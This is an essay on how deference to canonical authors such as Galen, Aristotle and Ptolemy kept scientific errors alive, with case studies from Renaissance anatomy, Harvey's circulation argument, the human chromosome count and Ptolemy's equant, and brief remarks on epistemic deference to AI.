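# How canonical authority kept intellectual errors in place, and how they were overturned

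## Canonical authority, deference and entrenched error

For centuries, scholars in several parts of the world learned their subjects from a small number of authoritative writers. Physicians in Europe and the Islamic world studied Galen, a second-century Greek doctor. European universities taught the natural world from Aristotle. Courts that applied Roman law read it through the Accursian Gloss, a set of thirteenth-century explanatory notes, and candidates for the Chinese civil service wrote their answers according to Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century philosopher. Some of these writers' mistakes lasted a very long time. Did they last because people deferred to the writers, or for a more ordinary reason, such as a lack of instruments? The question also matters today, now that many people take their answers from AI systems.

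In Galileo's *Dialogue on the Two Great World Systems* (1632, in the edition of 1953), the speaker Sagredo recalls a dissection in Venice at which an anatomist was looking for the origin of the nerves. Followers of Galen placed it in the brain, while the Peripatetics, the followers of Aristotle, placed it in the heart. The anatomist exposed a thick trunk of nerves that left the brain, ran down the spine and branched through the body, with only a thread going to the heart. A Peripatetic philosopher, asked whether this had persuaded him, answered that he would have had to agree if Aristotle had not plainly written the opposite.

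Galileo was arguing against the Aristotelians when he told this story, he gave it to a character who laughs at them, and he named nobody. The story is therefore sound evidence of what Aristotle's opponents thought of his followers, but much weaker evidence of what any follower did. Simplicio, the Aristotelian speaker, fairly replies that Aristotle would not have gained such authority without the force of his demonstrations. CSMBR's *Follow your Heart but Heed your Brain* also sets out an argument for placing the source of sensation in the heart. An animal stays alive by sensing what will help or harm it, so the source of sensation ought to lie where the source of life lies. The conclusion was wrong, and Gross (1995) calls the denial of the brain's role perhaps Aristotle's most egregious scientific error. The defenders of the brain, who were right, also had a canonical author in Galen. He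 traced the nerves correctly but described a network of blood vessels under the human brain that humans do not have.

### Three definitions

*Canonical authority* is the standing of a text or author whose statements a community accepts, teaches or enforces because of their source. The source can be a text rather than a person. *School Authors* explains that medieval scholars used the Latin word *auctor* for the fundamental text of a subject, whoever had written it, and called the standard textbook of church law either by its title, the *Decretum*, or by its editor's name, Gratian. A text can also gain this standing without being especially accurate. *Medieval Engagement with Authorial Intention* (Pasnau, 2023) describes how the commentaries on Aristotle by Averroes, a twelfth-century Muslim philosopher, began to become canonical themselves once universities put them in the curriculum.

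Philosophers use a narrower term, "epistemic authority". *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition under which a source has epistemic authority for someone only if it is in a much better position to know and the person correctly believes that it can help them. But a community can give canonical authority to a source that deserves it, one that used to deserve it, or one that never did.

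*Deference* is adopting a view because a source holds it, instead of relying on one's own judgment of the evidence. A person can treat an expert's opinion as one weighty reason among others, or let it replace their own reasons altogether, which philosophers call preemption. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption in *Epistemic Authority*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She holds that an authority is someone whom a conscientious person lets "stand in for" them in the search for truth. Galileo's Peripatetic defers in this full sense, because he concedes what he saw and then sets it aside. A colleague who said that Aristotle was usually right, but asked for a second dissection, would be treating Aristotle's opinion as only one reason among others.

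An *entrenched error* is a mistaken view that people keep holding although evidence against it is available to them. The term excludes mistakes that nobody at the time could have detected.

These definitions are easy to apply too broadly. Pasnau doubts that medieval readers were much more prone to defer to texts than modern ones are, even though a medieval lecture on Aristotle looks like deference. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, broke off a discussion of what Plato had meant, saying that philosophy studies how things are and not what individuals thought. Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan of the same period, wrote that he did not care what Aristotle meant. Readers could also cite an authority while changing his doctrine. Johnson (2019), in *Authority*, recalls the remark of the twelfth-century poet and theologian Alan of Lille that authority has a "wax nose", which people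 can bend in opposite directions. A citation of Aristotle therefore does not prove that the writer believed something because Aristotle had said it.

### Deference from trust, by rule and for reward

People defer for different reasons, and the reason affects what might eventually dislodge an error.

The familiar kind of deference is based on trust. Someone accepts a view because they think its source is likely to be right. Patients defer to doctors in this way, and Simplicio claims that Aristotle deserves the same deference. This trust depends on believing that the source is reliable, so a run of visible mistakes can weaken it.

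In deference by rule, an institution obliges people to follow a source whatever they think of it. A judge, for example, may have to apply a reading of the law that the judge considers wrong. The philosopher Joseph Raz described political authority along these lines, with the authority's directive replacing some of the subject's own reasons for acting. Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief, but *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) objects that political and epistemic authority differ too much for the argument to carry over. The historical record also gives some reason to keep them apart, since a university can order its masters to teach a doctrine but cannot order them to find it convincing.

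Rewards can make people defer to an authority without anyone ordering them to. Where an examination leads to a career and examiners favour one commentator's reading, candidates will learn that reading. Some will believe it and some won't, and after ten years of practice candidates may no longer know whether they believe it or have only learned to repeat it.

When a rule or reward favours a view, people may adopt it only in public, and their private opinion then leaves little trace. Nicholas of Autrecourt, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, wrote a treatise attacking the obsession with Aristotle, and opened it by declaring that he wished to say nothing against the faith or the decisions of the Church. Pasnau notes that such declarations grow more prominent the more an author feels at risk. The authorities still burned Autrecourt's works in 1346. Declarations like his show why historians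 cannot simply assume that people believed what they wrote when dissent was dangerous.

### Why deference is often reasonable

Deferring to experts can be reasonable, even for careful people. The classic defence is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which considers an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and cannot assess the evidence or perhaps even follow it. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief in the claim is rational if they have good reason to think that the expert has done the inquiry. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would become. Someone who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Checking one expert by asking another doesn't restore independence either,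 since it only adds another person to rely on.

Hardwig requires the chain of appeals to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters a good deal for canonical texts. If students trust their teachers, the teachers trust a commentary and the commentary relies on an author who died a thousand years ago, that author may be the only person who ever had the evidence. The chain can still be sound, but no living person could notice if it weren't.

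Lange traces another argument for deference, based on track records, to Raz and Zagzebski: if a source reliably does better than you, mixing in your own judgment will tend to make you less accurate. Suppose that, on 100 yes-or-no questions, a source gets 90 right, a reader working alone gets 70 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the source will be right on 27 of those and the reader on 7. A reader who cannot tell which 7 they are does best to defer every time, even though this means getting those 7 wrong.

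On those 7 questions, however, a reader has correctly seen that the source is wrong. If every reader defers and keeps quiet, nobody else learns of the errors. Eleven such readers who judged independently and took a majority vote would be right about 92 times in 100, slightly better than the source, but they lose that advantage if they all defer. So a policy that is sensible for each person can leave a community unable to correct its source. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, describes this dilemma without the arithmetic, saying that acquiescing to authorities is presumptively rational but also forecloses debate.

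Lange proposes deferring to a source by default and stopping when any of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the source's proven field, the source has shown bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the source plausibly never considered. Lange wrote these conditions for AI systems, but the last two fit the dissection in Venice quite well. The conditions are hard to apply because a person has to know the subject well enough to recognise when one is met, and people who have always deferred may lack that knowledge.

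### A test for blaming authority

Authority explains an error's survival if contrary evidence was available, people discounted it out of deference to the authority, and it gained ground when that deference weakened. All three conditions must hold, because an old error associated with a famous name may have survived for other reasons.

A historian who wants to blame authority for the persistence of an error has to rule out three other explanations. The view may have fitted the evidence people had at the time. They may have known of some mismatch but kept the view because they had no better theory and a flawed account was more useful than none. Or they may have lacked the means to observe the fact that would have refuted it. The best cases for ruling these out are those in which people accepted a certain grade of evidence on other subjects but refused it on this one, or cited the authority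 in writing as their reason for refusing.

A modern case shows how hard the test can be to apply. Human body cells normally contain 46 chromosomes, the structures that carry the genes, but for over thirty years biologists gave the number as 48. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, the American zoologist Theophilus Painter settled on 48 in the early 1920s, although he noted that the best cells showed only 46, and at least 40 studies then confirmed 48. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, who had accidentally found a way to spread chromosomes apart with a dilute salt solution, still reported 48. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that Hsu counted 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11.

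*The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) corrected the human chromosome count from 48 to 46. Tjio and Levan shortened the salt treatment and added a drug that makes dividing cells accumulate at the stage where chromosomes are easiest to see. They counted 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells from the lung tissue of four embryos. They also reported that another team, working on liver cells the previous spring, had repeatedly counted 46 but suspended its study because it could not find "all the 48 human chromosomes".

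Evidence against the count of 48 was certainly available by the 1950s. Tjio and Levan thought that a photograph Hsu had already published agreed better with 46. The liver team also discounted its own evidence in favour of the accepted figure, which is a very clear case of deference, although to a settled result and not a revered author. But the episode has trouble meeting the last requirement, because a better technique overturned the number before anyone's respect for it had declined. Tjio and Levan themselves said that counting had been extremely difficult with the earlier methods, and Harper, who reassessed the episode fifty years later, names both the missing techniques and "the power of previously accepted conclusions". It is reasonable to attribute most of the three decades to poor technique and to attribute to deference the last few years, when slides were good enough to count and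 people still found what they expected. Painter's best cells suggest that deference may explain somewhat more of the delay.

Evidence can also be available only in scattered form, long before anyone puts it together. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* describes a comparison of expert recommendations for treating heart attacks with what pooled trial results would have shown at the time. Clot-dissolving drugs could have been shown to work 13 years before more than half of the experts recommended them. No expert had to reject a decisive result in those years, because nobody had pooled the trials. That was a failure of some kind, but it differs from that of Galileo's philosopher, who had the nerves in front of him.

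### The selection problem

Historians can study only the errors that someone has exposed. Errors that people still hold look like knowledge, so nobody has written case histories of them. This limits what any collection of cases can establish, however careful the individual studies are.

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar difficulty. The "pessimistic induction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes, is the argument that since scientists later abandoned many successful theories, they will abandon today's theories too. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, replies that the lists behind such arguments are too small and selective to show how often successful theories fail. Larry Laudan's list has 12 theories and Peter Vickers's has 20, and neither is a random sample of all successful theories.

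A list of errors by Galen, Aristotle and other canonical authors omits the occasions on which they were right and their critics were wrong, so it doesn't show how often deference misleads people. A less obvious bias is that it includes only errors that were eventually corrected, so readers who rely on it will overestimate how well the methods of correction work.

One partial remedy is to choose the claims before judging them. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) took 474 conclusions from articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000 they judged 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and they put the "half-life of truth" at 45 years. This gives an error rate for one branch of medicine, but it counts only the errors that specialists had recognised by 2000. A mistake that all the judges shared would be counted as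 true.

The follow-up, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), bears on whether reputation is a sensible guide to truth. It compared the conclusions with their authors' h-index, a measure of how many much-cited papers a researcher has. The median was 28 for authors whose conclusions had held up and 19 for those whose conclusions had turned out false. Reputation and truth therefore went together to some extent, but authors may collect citations because their findings hold up, and judges may favour well-known names.

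### What different kinds of evidence can show

Covering all of this takes more than one kind of evidence. Case histories show who saw what, when, and what reason they gave for dismissing it, which is the sequence of events the three-part test needs. They can't show how often this happened. University statutes, oaths and examination syllabuses record what institutions demanded or rewarded, so they are good evidence for deference by rule and for reward. But a rule against an opinion doesn't show how many people obeyed it, and it may have been made because many people held that opinion.

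Commentaries and the work of scholars who checked old documents for errors and forgeries show where a writer departed from the canonical author while claiming to follow. Autrecourt's preface illustrates the weakness of these texts. Researchers can use citation records to trace a claim through thousands of publications and check whether later authors mentioned its refutation. The records rarely show why an author cited a work or whether the author had read it.

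Mathematical models can prove that errors can become entrenched under stated assumptions even when everyone is rational. In an information cascade, for example, each person copies earlier decisions and ignores their own evidence. Such a proof doesn't establish whether the assumptions held in Padua or Beijing. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave as a model predicts, and the experimenter controls what each participant sees, so a lack of evidence can't be mistaken for deference. Experiments and studies of AI use have a large advantage over historical research because the researcher can know beforehand which answers are wrong, and can therefore count the errors that nobody catches. But these studies are too short to show that an error would outlive the people who accept it, even if they show that participants defer to a wrong answer for an afternoon.

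## Galen's anatomy and the return to human dissection

Galen's anatomy is a good first case history because anyone who dissected a human corpse could have checked it. Galen dissected apes, oxen, sheep and other animals, and assumed that people were built in much the same way. He saw something of the human body during his four years as physician to the gladiators of Pergamum (Xiang and Venkatesan, 2022, *The role of Vesalius and his contemporaries in the transfiguration of human anatomical science*), and he could also handle dried human bones. But he probably never dissected a fresh human corpse, and many of his mistakes come from describing other animals. Porter, in *Vesalius*, lists a lower jaw made of two bones instead of one, a breastbone with seven segments instead of three, and a liver with five lobes, a shape found in lower animals.

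Galen also explained what every part of the body was for, and his *On the Usefulness of the Parts* assumes that each has a specific purpose, according to Becker Medical Library. *The Study of Man* (Debus, 1978) outlines his system, in which the liver made blood and the veins carried it out to nourish the body. A little blood seeped through pores in the septum, the wall between the heart's right and left ventricles, and mixed with air from the lungs to become "vital spirit". At the base of the skull, a net of fine arteries called the *rete mirabile*, or "wonderful net", refined this into "animal spirit", which the brain used for reasoning and sent through hollow nerves to move the limbs. Galen justified the net by arguing that a material must spend a long time in an organ to change completely, and that a tangle of tiny vessels would hold it there (quoted in Pranghofer, 2009, *It could be Seen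 more Clearly in Unreasonable Animals than in Humans*).

Humans have neither the pores Galen described in the wall between the heart's ventricles nor the net of blood vessels he described at the base of the brain. But his system used the pores to explain how blood reached the arteries and the net to explain how the brain got its animal spirit, so an anatomist who denied that they existed left both unexplained.

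### The net under the brain

Sheep and oxen do have a rete mirabile. Galen credited its discovery to Herophilus, an Alexandrian anatomist of the third century BC who had dissected people, so later readers had some reason to think that someone had seen it in a human head. Mondino de' Liuzzi, a professor at Bologna, dissected an executed woman in 1315 and wrote a dissection manual, the *Anathomia*, about a year later. *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy* (Parent, 2019) reports that the manual included detailed instructions for dissecting the net. The human brain has a ring of arteries in the same place, so a student who expected a net might well think they had found one.

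Berengario da Carpi, who taught surgery at Bologna, wrote in his commentary on Mondino (1521) that he had dissected more than a hundred heads almost solely to look for the net Galen had described. He had often seen and touched something like a network beside the pituitary gland, but he could not decide whether it was the one Galen meant.

Berengario then tried a more decisive test. Galen had written that the arteries split into a net of fine branches just above the base of the skull, which joined up again into two arteries that rose to the brain. If so, a probe pushed down either of the upper arteries should run into the net. Berengario pushed a thin stylus down them many times, and it went straight through to the bone. He concluded that Galen had imagined the net without seeing it, and that everyone since had described it relying on Galen's opinion.

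Although Berengario had removed a structure from human anatomy, he left the theory that required it almost unchanged. He kept the animal spirit and moved its production to the small arteries of the pia mater, the thin membrane around the brain. He argued that nature does not use many parts for what a few can achieve, an argument Galen could have made.

Other anatomists kept drawing the net. Johann Dryander of Marburg printed a picture of it in 1537. Andreas Vesalius, a young lecturer at Padua who would become Galen's most famous critic, printed another in 1538, in a set of six anatomical plates. A student named Baldasar Heseler took notes on the course of dissections Vesalius gave at Bologna in 1540. Pranghofer found from these notes that Vesalius showed the net in a sheep's head at the fifteenth demonstration and in a human head at the twenty-fifth.

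Three years later, in *De humani corporis fabrica* ("On the Fabric of the Human Body", usually called the *Fabrica*), Vesalius denied that humans had the net. He also confessed, in a passage quoted in *Vesalius* (Pearce, 2017), that he had been so anxious not to seem unable to find it that he had deceived his audiences with a sheep's head, showing them "something I had never found in a human one". He did not mention Berengario, and he harshly criticized anatomists who had described the net on Galen's word alone.

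Pranghofer takes the Bologna notes to mean that Vesalius still firmly believed in the human net in 1540, but the confession suggests that he had already looked for it without success. Both may be true, since a young anatomist who can't find what every authority describes can easily blame his own technique. Whatever he believed, he had seen a failure signal, an observable mismatch that shows a view to be mistaken, and had kept it from the people watching him. If others did the same, each anatomist who failed to find the net would have thought he was the only one.

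Fear for a reputation can't be the whole explanation, though. Leonardo da Vinci dissected human bodies and had no professorship to protect, yet he seems to have drawn what he expected to see. He drew the net at the base of a human brain, and Torbicki (2021) writes in *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* that his most famous drawings of the heart include small pores through the septum.

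So far the three-part test fits fairly well. Contrary evidence had been in print since 1521, and Vesalius testified that he had suppressed his own. The later history fits much less well, because belief in the human net outlasted the Galenic theory that had required it. In 1658 the Swiss physician Johann Jakob Wepfer reviewed the literature over fourteen pages and concluded that humans had no such structure. Thomas Willis, an Oxford professor, mostly agreed in 1664, but made an exception for men "of a slender wit". Both thought that in animals the net slowed or eased the flow of blood into the brain, a function unrelated to making spirits. Yet Henry Ridley insisted in 1695 that he had never failed to find it in people, and the Edinburgh professor Alexander Monro *secundus* still described it in 1783. Monro's father had already dismissed Galen's explanation of it as "frivolous".

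These later anatomists relied on their own dissections, and on injections of wax or coloured fluid that made small vessels visible. Pranghofer points out that one anatomist could call the same branches a rete mirabile that another took as proof that there wasn't one. Galen's authority explains how the rete mirabile entered the textbooks, but by 1700 unclear observations probably did more than his authority to keep it there.

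### The pores in the heart

Unlike the net, which was supposed to be visible, the pores in the septum could be too small to see, so failing to find them proved little.

In the *Fabrica* of 1543, Vesalius marvelled that the Creator made blood sweat from the right ventricle into the left through passages "which escape the human vision". Porter reads this as an implicit denial that the passages existed, and it may have been one, but a pious reader could also have taken it at face value. In the second edition, of 1555, Vesalius wrote much more plainly that the septum has pits in its surface but none that the senses can follow through to the other side, and that he had not seen even the most obscure passage (quoted in Zampieri and Zanatta, *The revolution of Andreas Vesalius*).

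He also explained his earlier caution. He wrote that he had not believed Galen's teaching was entirely true, but had largely fitted his account of the heart to it because he still hesitated to propose a completely new use for the parts. This was a kind of deference, but a careful scientist without a better theory might have done the same. Blood plainly filled the arteries, and anyone who denied that it passed through the pores had to explain how it got there.

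Realdo Colombo, who succeeded Vesalius at Padua, described another route for the blood in 1559, from the right ventricle through the lungs to the left ventricle. Michael Servetus had published a similar account in 1553, and the Syrian physician Ibn al-Nafis had described this route three centuries earlier.

William Harvey, an English physician who had studied at Padua, rejected the pores between the ventricles in *De motu cordis* ("On the Motion of the Heart", 1628). Xiang and Venkatesan quote his best argument, that because the two ventricles contract and expand at the same time, neither could draw blood from the other even if there were holes between them. This argument applied equally to pores that nobody could see.

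Harvey then asked how much blood the heart moves. In a corpse he had found that the left ventricle held more than two ounces. To be cautious, he supposed that a beat expelled only a fraction of the contents, somewhere between a quarter and an eighth, and he tried three amounts: half an ounce, three drachms and one drachm, with eight drachms to the ounce. The valves stop this blood from returning. He put the number of beats in half an hour at more than a thousand, and in some people at two, three or even four thousand. With an ounce of about 31 grams, a thousand beats give these totals:

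| Blood expelled per beat | Total after 1,000 beats | Modern equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Half an ounce | 500 ounces | 15.6 kg |
| Three drachms | 375 ounces | 11.7 kg |
| One drachm | 125 ounces | 3.9 kg |

Harvey wrote that each of these amounts exceeded the blood in the whole body. The lowest is actually a little less than the five litres or so in an adult, but he assumed a thousand beats in half an hour, which is only about half the normal resting rate. Over a whole day, even the lowest figure comes to 6,000 ounces, or about 187 kilograms. On Galen's theory, the liver would have to make all of this from food and the body would have to use it up. Harvey made the same calculation for a sheep. At one scruple (a third of a drachm) per beat, its heart would expel about three and a half pounds of blood in half an hour, and he had established that a sheep contains no more than four pounds. He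 concluded that the same blood must be going round.

Harvey's argument holds even though his figures were too low. A resting human heart expels about 70 millilitres per beat, nearly twenty times his lowest estimate, so his error only made the case look weaker than it was. He needed only the volume of a dead heart, a cautious guess at the fraction expelled and a count of the pulse. Galen could have obtained all three, although Torbicki says that earlier physicians had no means of calculating blood flow beyond watching wounds bleed. Harvey did lack the technology to confirm the last link. He had to assume that tiny vessels joined the arteries to the veins, and Marcello Malpighi found them with a microscope after Harvey's death.

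Deference to Galen explains less about why anatomists kept believing in pores in the heart's septum than about why they kept believing in the rete mirabile, a net of vessels he described at the base of the brain. The theory that required the pores had no widely known rival for a long time, and its defenders could always say the pores were too small to see. Still, only habit and respect for Galen seem to have stopped anyone before Harvey from testing the theory by multiplying the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat by the number of beats.

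### How Galen's defenders answered

Heseler's notes also record an argument like the one in Galileo's story of the Venetian dissection, but Heseler witnessed this one and named the people involved. Stanford University's *Andreas Vesalius (1514-1564)* includes a translation of the passage. Matthaeus Curtius, a senior professor, lectured at Bologna in 1540 while Vesalius demonstrated on the bodies. They disagreed about the azygos vein, which drains blood from the chest wall, and therefore about where to bleed a patient with pleurisy. After one lecture, Vesalius led Curtius to two opened corpses and asked him to leave Galen aside and look at them.

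Curtius refused to abandon Galen, "because he [Galen] always well understood everything". He admitted that he was no anatomist, but suggested that other veins might also feed the ribs. When Vesalius asked him to point them out, Curtius asked whether Vesalius meant to deny the ducts of nature. Vesalius complained that Curtius was talking about invisible things. They parted politely without settling the dispute.

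This is an unusually clear record of someone discounting evidence because it conflicted with a source. But even Vesalius was selective in challenging Galen. Three demonstrations later, by Heseler's count, he showed the students a rete mirabile in a human head. In a letter on bloodletting published the year before, he had written that he was almost as afraid to dispute Galen's authority as to doubt the immortality of the soul.

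The most notorious defence came from Jacobus Sylvius (Jacques Dubois), who had taught Vesalius in Paris. Torbicki reports that he held Galen's descriptions to be correct and argued that the human body must have changed in the centuries since. If every mismatch between Galen's text and a corpse is explained this way, no dissection can show that Galen was wrong. Comparing old skeletons with new ones could have tested the claim, but Sylvius did not offer it as a hypothesis to test. Vesalius may have heard the argument by 1540, when he took care to tell Curtius that the vein was the same "today just as it was in his time".

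A milder version was much older. Xiang and Venkatesan write that when a body failed to match Galen, lecturers would declare the body abnormal. Because bodies do vary, this was a fair reply to someone who had opened one or two, but a poor one to Berengario, who had examined a hundred heads. The strength of an anatomist's case against Galen therefore depended heavily on how many bodies they could examine.

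In 1551 Sylvius published a pamphlet calling Vesalius a madman who was poisoning the air of Europe. But Colombo and Gabriele Falloppio, who later held the Padua chair, criticised the *Fabrica* for real mistakes, not out of loyalty to Galen. For example, Vesalius had based part of his account of the blood vessels on animals, as Galen had.

### Two centuries of open bodies

The historian Katharine Park has shown that the medieval Church did not ban dissection, although a ban is a popular explanation for why nobody could check Galen's anatomy. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Debunking a myth*, she says the ban is a nineteenth-century myth, like the belief that everyone before Columbus thought the world was flat. She found cases in Florence of a wealthy husband who asked for an autopsy of his wife, and a father who wanted his dead son examined so that a physician could advise him about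 his other children. People even opened the bodies of holy women to look for signs of Christ in the heart.

Universities also dissected bodies openly. Students and townspeople watched Mondino's dissection in 1315. Zampieri and Zanatta note that a statute at Padua entitled the university to the bodies of two executed criminals a year. Anatomists had been opening human bodies for about two hundred years when Berengario published his doubts.

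A shortage of bodies may still have mattered. Anatomists had only two a year, and Pearce says a dissection lasted about three days, which left little time for a delicate search under the brain. In 1539 a Paduan judge allowed Vesalius to dissect executed criminals, and he broke with Galen after gaining this larger supply. But Mondino's successors had enough bodies to notice that the jaw was a single bone.

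How anatomists used the bodies seems more important. Usually a professor sat in a raised chair and read from a text while an assistant pointed to the parts and a barber did the cutting. In the preface to the *Fabrica*, Vesalius compared such professors to jackdaws, cackling about things they had never tried, and said that a butcher could have taught the spectators more. He added that the barbers were too unskilled in languages to explain what they had cut. If he was right, the barber was best placed to notice a mistake but couldn't describe it to the learned audience, while the professor, who could have published it, was reading instead of examining the body.

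Vesalius used his complaints to praise himself by contrast, and they were not original. *Introduction to the introductory texts* (Vons and Velut, 2014) shows that other anatomists of the time opened their books with similar grievances, in similar words. Mondino probably did some of his own cutting, and Berengario certainly did, so the division of labour can't account for every failure to notice Galen's errors.

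The purpose of dissection may explain more. Mondino dissected to show where to find the parts Galen had described. A student who dissects for that reason assumes the text is correct and blames his own skill when he can't find a part. Vesalius's behaviour with the sheep's head makes sense on that assumption. Berengario, however, used his stylus to find out whether Galen's description could be true.

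### Print, pictures and Galen's own advice

Printing brought corrections to more people than any dissecting room could. Leonardo's drawings of the brain, some of them quite accurate, stayed unpublished and were useful only to a few friends. Vesalius's *Fabrica* had more than two hundred woodcuts, and Becker Medical Library's *Vesalius in Italy, and Writing the Fabrica* suggests that he chose a printer in Basel partly to reach France, Germany and Italy. The pictures let people who could not attend a dissection compare his claims with a body available to them, or at least with Galen's text.

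But printers spread mistakes just as efficiently. Within a few years, publishers in several cities had pirated Vesalius's plates of 1538, which showed a rete mirabile in humans. In the *Fabrica*, Vesalius included a drawing of the net as Galen described it, separate from the brain to show that it did not belong there. The Spanish anatomist Juan Valverde, who agreed with Vesalius, copied the drawing. Andreas Laurentius of Montpellier, who believed that humans did have the net, then took the drawing from Valverde for a textbook that went through eleven editions between 1599 and 1628. Readers who saw the picture without Vesalius's argument could not tell that he had drawn it to refute Galen.

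Newly available Greek texts had a similarly mixed effect. A Venetian press printed Galen's complete works in Greek in 1525, and scholars who admired the ancients, such as Sylvius, regarded him more highly than ever. Yet the recovered books included *On Anatomical Procedures*, in which Galen tells students to learn the shape of the bones by looking at real ones rather than relying on books. He says they should go to Alexandria if only to see the human skeletons that teachers show there, and should dissect apes if they can't go. Porter thinks the book's rediscovery led humanists to campaign for anatomy, and that Vesalius owed his post at Padua partly to them.

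In his preface, Vesalius recalls that Galen refused, even as an old man, to let servants skin his apes for him, and that he often corrected his own earlier books. Vesalius could therefore claim to be following Galen's example while listing more than two hundred of Galen's mistakes. The Persian physician Razi had written a book of doubts about Galen some six centuries earlier, but criticism alone had not been enough to overturn Galen's authority.

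The last condition of the three-part test, that the evidence gained ground as deference weakened, is therefore awkward to apply here. Galen's general prestige was high, and probably rising, when Vesalius began to correct him. But the habit of accepting Galen's descriptions without checking them had weakened, partly because of his own advice. Becker Medical Library describes the *Fabrica* as in many ways a Galenic text, since it begins with the bones, as Galen did, and presents every part as suited to a purpose. In the preface, Vesalius even recommended the book to medical students as an aid to understanding Galen.

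## Ptolemy's astronomy, an error that predicted well

Claudius Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, wrote a treatise later called the *Almagest*. It placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe, and most astronomers in Europe and the Islamic world accepted this for about 1,400 years. Ptolemy's mistake was harder to see than Galen's because his calculations usually put the planets near where people saw them. His followers therefore had a reason besides his authority to trust him, so it is harder to say how much deference helped his system last.

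### Deferents, epicycles and equants

Seen from the Earth, the planets drift eastward against the stars at varying speeds. Sometimes a planet stops, moves backwards for a while, then moves forward again. Ptolemy explained the backward motion with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, while the centre of the epicycle moves around a larger one, the *deferent*. When the planet passes through the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, it moves against the general drift and can appear to go backwards.

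To vary the speed, Ptolemy made the deferent *eccentric*, placing its centre some way from the Earth. Anything travelling around it then looks faster on the near side and slower on the far side. He also added the *equant*, a point as far from the deferent's centre as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. The centre of the epicycle moves through equal angles in equal times as seen from the equant, so its real speed changes and is greatest when it is nearest the Earth.

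A model centred on the Earth can give the same apparent positions as one centred on the Sun, because an observer sees only how a planet moves relative to the Earth. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, starts with planets circling the Sun and subtracts the Earth's motion from each. This leaves every planet with two circular motions, its own and a reversed copy of the Earth's. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the deferent represents the planet's orbit and the epicycle represents the Earth's, while for Mercury and Venus the roles are reversed. Ptolemy could measure directions but not distances, so he could not tell the two arrangements apart. His figures for Mars imply that it is 1.519 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, compared with the modern value of 1.524.

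### How close the equant came to an ellipse

In 1609 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler announced that Mars moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus, and that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The empty focus lies where Ptolemy would have put the equant. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, show that a planet's angular speed around this point is nearly constant. The speed is exactly the same at the planet's nearest and farthest points from the Sun, where ancient astronomers made many of their measurements.

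The remaining error is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the orbit's eccentricity, the distance from its centre to the Sun divided by its longest radius. Let *M* be the mean anomaly, the angle a planet moving at a steady rate would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun. The planet's true angle, seen from the Sun, is *M* plus a correction. Fitzpatrick derives this correction for a circle with an equant in *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) and for an ellipse in *Model of Kepler* (2010), leaving out smaller terms. The table adds an off-centre circle with no equant and applies all three formulas to Mars, for which *e* is a little over 0.093.

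| Model | Correction to *M* | Mars at *M* = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Off-centre circle, steady speed | 2*e* sin *M* + 2*e*² sin 2*M* | 8° 34′ |
| Circle with equant (Ptolemy) | 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M* | 8° 4′ |
| Ellipse (Kepler) | 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M* | 8° 12′ |

Ptolemy's correction differs from Kepler's by (1/4)*e*² sin 2*M*. The gap is widest when *M* is 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°, where for Mars it reaches about 7.5 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), or about a quarter of the full Moon's apparent width. Without the equant, it would be three times as wide. For Jupiter, the gap is only about 2 arcminutes because the orbit is rounder.

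Kepler found almost exactly this error. He tested a Ptolemaic-style model of Mars against the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, and the largest mismatch was 8 arcminutes. In a passage translated in *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, by Kepler's Discovery, he said that Ptolemy had not claimed an accuracy better than 10 arcminutes. Tycho's observations were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, so Kepler could not ignore the mismatch. He wrote that those 8 minutes alone had led to the reform of all astronomy.

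Fitzpatrick concludes in *Kepler's Model of the Solar System* (2010) that Ptolemy could not have detected the difference between the ellipse and his circles. This is slightly too generous to Ptolemy. Gingerich explains in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (2011) that Kepler's 8-arcminute discrepancy is an angle seen from the Sun, and that seen from Earth it grows to nearly half a degree when the Earth passes close to Mars. A careful ancient observer could have seen half a degree, but would first have had to correct some much larger errors.

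### Errors of five degrees

On 10 August 1593, Tycho found Mars at a longitude of 346° 7½′. The Alfonsine Tables, which thirteenth-century astronomers had calculated from Ptolemy's theory, put it at 351° 26′, more than 5° too far ahead. The Prutenic Tables, based on the Sun-centred theory that Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, put it at 342° 0′, more than 4° behind. Gingerich found that errors of nearly 5° recur for a few weeks every 32 years.

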